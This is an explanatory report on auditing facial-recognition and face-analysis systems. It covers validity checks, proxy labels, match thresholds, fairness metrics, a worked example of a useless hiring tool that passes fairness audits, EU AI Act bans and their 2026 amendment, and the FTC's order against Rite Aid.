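The score should at least be reliable, meaning it stays about the same if the person hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher, Tim Clifford, whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The app that gave Jonathan Jarry a different temperament when he smiled has the same fault.

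A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which an auditor could apply to the honesty score as follows.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the honesty score |
|---|---|
| Face (meaning "at first sight") | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the score cover what people mean by honesty, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of honesty that somebody has already validated? |
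| Discriminant | Does it follow something else, such as age or attractiveness, more closely than honesty should? |
| Predictive | Does it predict relevant facts that the developer didn't build into it, such as theft at work? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded theories about honesty? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when employers use it? |

A supplier is likely to offer two kinds of evidence that are weaker than they sound. One is agreement with another test or with human judges. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". The other is accuracy on photographs that the developer held back from training. This accuracy shows that the model has learned to predict the labels, but the labels may be wrong. Predictive validity requires a comparison with something outside the system. *Measurement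 Without Validity* (2026) says that people who evaluate AI still pay limited attention to construct validity.

In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict criminality from faces "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality comes from bias in the category of "criminality" itself. Raji and colleagues class the task as "conceptually impossible", so no developer could make it work.

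An auditor doesn't have to go that far. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments of this kind can rest on contested philosophical grounds and be hard to use in practice. The auditor only has to ask the supplier for evidence of a link strong enough for the decision. The weak signal in the laboratory study of political views, for example, would not be strong enough for judging individuals.

### Labels and shortcuts

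American health programmes have used software to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but trained the software to predict who would cost the most to treat. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predictions with patients' actual health. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients, and software that predicted costs perfectly could still have picked the wrong people. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

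An auditor of a face system can make the same kind of comparison by checking a sample of the labels against a second record. Some labels have no adequate second record. For example, police never learn of many crimes. Raji and colleagues call many predictive policing tools "practically impossible" because the accurate data they need will never exist.

To find shortcuts, the auditor can photograph new people under the same conditions, as Kosinski and colleagues did, or blur the pictures until no facial features remain, as Leuner did. If the scores are just as accurate after blurring, the model may not be using facial features. Matching software can use shortcuts too. If a test pairs two photographs from the same afternoon, the lighting or a shirt collar could help the software match them. A better test uses pairs taken years apart in different places.

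### The threshold in use

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold for a match at 95% or 99%. The ACLU had used the default setting, and Raji and colleagues write that Amazon itself had promoted thresholds of 80% or 85%. Advice to use a higher threshold was in manuals that customers didn't read, and at least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

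Amazon could be right that the software does well at a 99% threshold, but that doesn't help someone whom police scan at 80%. The auditor needs to read the threshold from the system in use. If the supplier later changes the threshold, someone has to repeat the fourth check.

The auditor also has to decide which error rates should be equal across groups. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 of those scanned in the first group and 20 in the second are on a watchlist. For both groups, the software recognises 90% of the people on the list and falsely flags 1% of everyone else.

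| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 99 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 48% | 15% |

The error rates are the same, but an officer has much less reason to believe an alert about someone in the second group.

The same problem caused the dispute over COMPAS. When ProPublica reported that its error rates differed for Black and white defendants, Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards if the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a disagreement about values, which mathematics can clarify but not settle. For a camera on a street, an auditor could reasonably report both the false alert rate, which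 matters most to passers-by, and the share of alerts that are correct, which officers can use to judge how cautious to be.

### Who gets scanned, and what follows

An auditor can't answer the last two questions with a laboratory test, because the answers depend on the people using the system. For example, the figures from South Wales came from police records of whom officers had scanned.

An auditor should also look at the photographs that users submit. According to Raji and colleagues, the Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. A test with sharp portraits would have been a poor guide to how often those searches returned the wrong person.

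Human reviewers may also fail to challenge a system's mistakes. When Idaho used a formula to limit disabled people's benefits, the officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. An auditor could test whether a facial recognition team's reviewers catch errors by mixing known false matches into the team's training exercises and counting how many they reject.

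*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) recommends auditing the process as well as the results, an idea taken from tax inspection. In Australia and Malaysia, auditors examined how companies prepared their accounts instead of looking only at the documents they submitted, and the companies later paid more of the tax they owed. For a face system, this would mean asking how the developer collected its data, which tests it ran and what safeguards it used.

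### A fair test of nothing

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that sorts applicants into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" based on their faces. The company trained the tool on ratings by human judges, and the tool agrees with the judges 90% of the time in every ethnic group. The company advertises it as accurate and unbiased.

To test the tool, an employer hires 1,000 applicants from each of two groups without looking at their scores, and records who steals from the company over the next year. The judges had rated 500 people in each group trustworthy. Theft is unrelated to the ratings.

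| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreement between tool and judges | 90% | 90% |
| People the tool would accept | 500 | 500 |
| Thieves among them | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| People the tool would reject | 500 | 500 |
| Thieves among them | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Honest people the tool would reject | 475 of 950 (50%) | 475 of 950 (50%) |

The tool passes every comparison between the groups. It accepts the same share of each, so it satisfies the four-fifths rule used in many hiring audits. Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Its errors are also equal between the groups, whether measured against the judges' ratings or against theft. But rejecting 500 people from each group at random would produce the same expected results.

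This isn't a coincidence. If a score has no connection with honesty within a group, honest and dishonest members have the same chance of rejection:

P(reject | honest, group) = P(reject | dishonest, group) = P(reject | group)

A useless tool therefore has equal error rates across groups whenever it rejects the same share of each group. Fairness measures of this kind compare one group with another. To learn whether the tool works, the employer has to compare high scorers with low scorers within the same group.

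Real judges might also distrust one group more than the other. Suppose they call 60% of the first group and 40% of the second trustworthy, and in each group the tool reverses a tenth of their "trustworthy" judgments and a tenth of their "untrustworthy" ones. The tool then calls 58% of the first group trustworthy (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 42% of the second. It still agrees with the judges 90% of the time in both groups, because it copies their prejudice equally well in each.

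This would fail the four-fifths rule, since 42 is only 72% of 58. The company could then adjust its cut-offs until the tool accepted half of each group. The adjusted version would treat the second group better, and an employer who insisted on using the tool should prefer it. But it would still turn away honest people from both groups for no reason. Jacobs and Wallach quote Eckhouse and colleagues, who compare such problems to layers and argue that "the fairness of the top layers is irrelevant" if nobody has checked the bottom one.

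#### A matcher with unequal errors

Suppose an office door opens for employees by matching their faces. It wrongly admits 1 in 10,000 strangers from one group and 10 in 10,000 from another. By the usual measures it is less fair than the hiring tool, but it is much easier to improve. Each person has a real identity that can be recognized from their face, and the employer can use its records to identify each mistake. The supplier can retrain the software on more varied faces, then test whether the second error rate has fallen to 2 in 10,000. Several companies in NIST's tests have reduced their disparities over time.

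More training could raise the hiring tool's agreement with the judges from 90% to 99%. The tool would then reproduce their impressions more accurately without predicting theft any better.

The door's owner still has to decide what to do until the repair arrives. For a storeroom, adding a passcode might be enough. Police who search for suspects with similar software could do more harm with the same error rates, so they have a stronger reason to wait for the repair before using it.

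### Do audits legitimise systems that should not exist?

By early 2020, several bills and policy proposals recommended using audits such as Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* and NIST's tests as conditions for approving face systems. Buolamwini and Gebru objected in *Saving Face*, a paper they wrote with Raji and others. *Saving Face* argued that an audit can "stall or halt deployment" but can't justify deployment by itself. Passing an audit shows only that a system avoided one kind of failure on one set of photographs.

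To show how narrow an audit's influence can be, one study tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 80 celebrities, 20 in each combination of two sexes and two skin-tone groups. Earlier audits had tested how well Microsoft's and Amazon's products guessed gender, but had not tested Clarifai's.

| Company | Gap between best and worst group, guessing gender | Gap between best and worst group, guessing age |
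|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had very small gaps on the task that auditors had publicised but large gaps on one they hadn't. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors measure. The evidence is thin, because 20 celebrities are a small sample and the lighter-skinned women were 32 on average while the darker-skinned men were 41, which could affect how well software guesses their ages. Also, nobody had measured the gaps in age-guessing accuracy before the earlier audits.

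Their other objection, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is that auditing how well software guesses gender may encourage companies to improve a product they ought to drop. Gender classifiers can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the companies consider the answers correct. Jacobs and Wallach similarly worry that if a system is called "fair", buyers may adopt it without asking anything else.

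Audits can also harm the people they are meant to protect. To balance their test set, Raji and colleagues had to draw more heavily on the small supply of photographs of Black celebrities, so each one was twice as likely to be included as a photograph of a white celebrity. None of the celebrities had agreed to take part. A start-up also made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces without seeking their active consent. Publishing a test set helps other researchers check the results, but it also lets companies train on the photographs until the test is useless.

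#### The reply

Audits have also helped to take products off the market. IBM, which did badly in *Gender Shades*, removed facial recognition from its public programming interface in September 2019. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini included it in their second audit. HireVue also dropped facial analysis around the time of an audit. If critics refuse to test a system, the only test results may come from its supplier.

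These examples are encouraging but not conclusive, because the companies may have had other reasons for acting. Raji and colleagues also point out that business customers may keep using a restricted product while outsiders find it harder to test. They consider this a drawback of naming companies, even though the restriction also keeps some developers from using a flawed product.

The objection to audits is most convincing when the audit covers only error rates. The hiring tool would pass such an audit, but an audit that starts with the first check would give a regulator good evidence for banning it. Raji and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people can weigh the harms and benefits of a product that works, but that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

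Some systems should be banned even if they work. Software that identifies gay people becomes more dangerous as it gets more accurate, so passing the first four checks would be an argument against it. A ban also makes sense if the system's owner can't control the harm, for example because the people who use it routinely ignore its limits. And if almost every product of one kind fails for the same reason, a regulator may prefer a single ban to hundreds of audits.

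It is difficult to define what a ban should cover. A broad definition may prohibit useful systems, such as ones that help autistic people interpret expressions, while a narrow one lets a company keep selling much the same product under a different description.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act bans some face systems and leaves others to testing. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published guidelines on them the same week. The law firm Freshfields notes in its commentary *EU AI Act unpacked 28* that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

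The Act bans systems that use a person's biometric data, such as an image of their face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A product based on Wang and Kosinski's study would be illegal even if it worked. The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, which appears to let developers check whether their photographs include enough people from each group.

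**Emotions at work and in education.** The EU AI Act bars employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extends this ban to cover job applicants and candidates for admission. It also interprets the exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to look for burnout or prevent theft. An employer may use AI to detect a smile, but not to infer from it that an employee is happy. Detecting a tired driver is also legal, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

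The ban seems to depend more on who has power over whom than on whether the software works. A call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger but not its employees', though nothing suggests that the inference is more reliable for customers. A supermarket system that uses cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery would probably fail the first check, but the European Commission says this ban doesn't prohibit it if the supermarket has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track employees.

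**Crime prediction.** The Act bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The Bundesnetzagentur's examples include police who predict crime from biometric data alone, so a police force could not use a detector like Wu and Zhang's. The ban doesn't cover software that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

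Because the ban includes the word "solely", a supplier might add a trivial piece of information to a face score and argue that the ban no longer applies. The Commission anticipates this argument and says that any other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A system that meets this requirement could still legally include a worthless face score, and an auditor would have to find that the score contributed nothing.

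In the EU, police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for certain listed purposes. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that police may not use it to find a shoplifter, but can seek authorisation to use it in cases of certain serious crimes. The restriction reflects a fear of what police could do with a system that works. It doesn't imply that matching is invalid, since faces do show identity.

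#### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation did not change the bans on face analysis.

The more important change for auditors is a new Article 4a, which expands when developers and users of AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

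This makes the fourth check easier to do legally, but the safeguards could hinder audits. A company may struggle to share the data with an outside auditor if no other party can access it. If the company deletes the data after fixing one version, the next auditor will have to collect it again. The article also creates no new duty to look for bias in systems outside the Act's "high-risk" class.

High-risk systems, including many used in hiring and policing, will have to meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. The amendment postponed these requirements for most such uses by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

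### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a list of banned technologies. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct.

Rite Aid's system would have passed the first check, since it matched faces. Most of the FTC's allegations concern the last three checks. The company did not ask how accurate the software was before using it, and did not track false alerts afterwards. Its watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from sources such as security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes with people whose alleged misconduct had taken place thousands of miles away. It flagged one person at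 dozens of stores across the country.

Rite Aid's system was more likely to produce false alerts in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (2024), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that Rite Aid had used the system disproportionately in stores in mostly non-white areas. Uneven scanning and uneven error rates multiply each other, as they do with police phone scans.

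Employees acted on the alerts by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave or calling the police, sometimes in front of the customers' friends or family. The company did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a pilot that it ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

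The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to notify people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints. It would have to stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks.

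These terms fit a technology that can work but that one company had used recklessly, and they came years after the harm. The FTC could also use its power over deceptive claims against the seller of the invented hiring tool, because Raji and colleagues explain that the agency only has to show that a claim is misleading, not that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

### Banned uses and tested uses

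| Use | Position under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police predicting crime from a face alone | Banned |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from a face | Banned, except when labelling or filtering lawful datasets |
| Inferring the emotions of employees, applicants or students | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Police scanning public places live | Banned, except for listed purposes such as certain serious crimes |
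| Inferring customers' emotions | Left to testing and other rules |
| Searching a police database for the person in a still | Left to testing and other rules |
| Estimating a customer's age | Left to testing and other rules |
| Scoring an applicant's trustworthiness from a face | Probably left to testing |

Trustworthiness, in the last row, is harder to classify because it is neither an emotion nor one of the sensitive categories. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, and the Commission's examples include a city that scores its residents' trustworthiness. But that ban requires data from "a certain period of time", so a score from a single interview probably falls outside it. A regulator could still argue that a particular tool is illegal because it works by detecting emotions.

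Otherwise, the hiring tool would count as a high-risk system, and its supplier would have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. An auditor who then checked only whether it treated ethnic groups equally would find nothing wrong with it.
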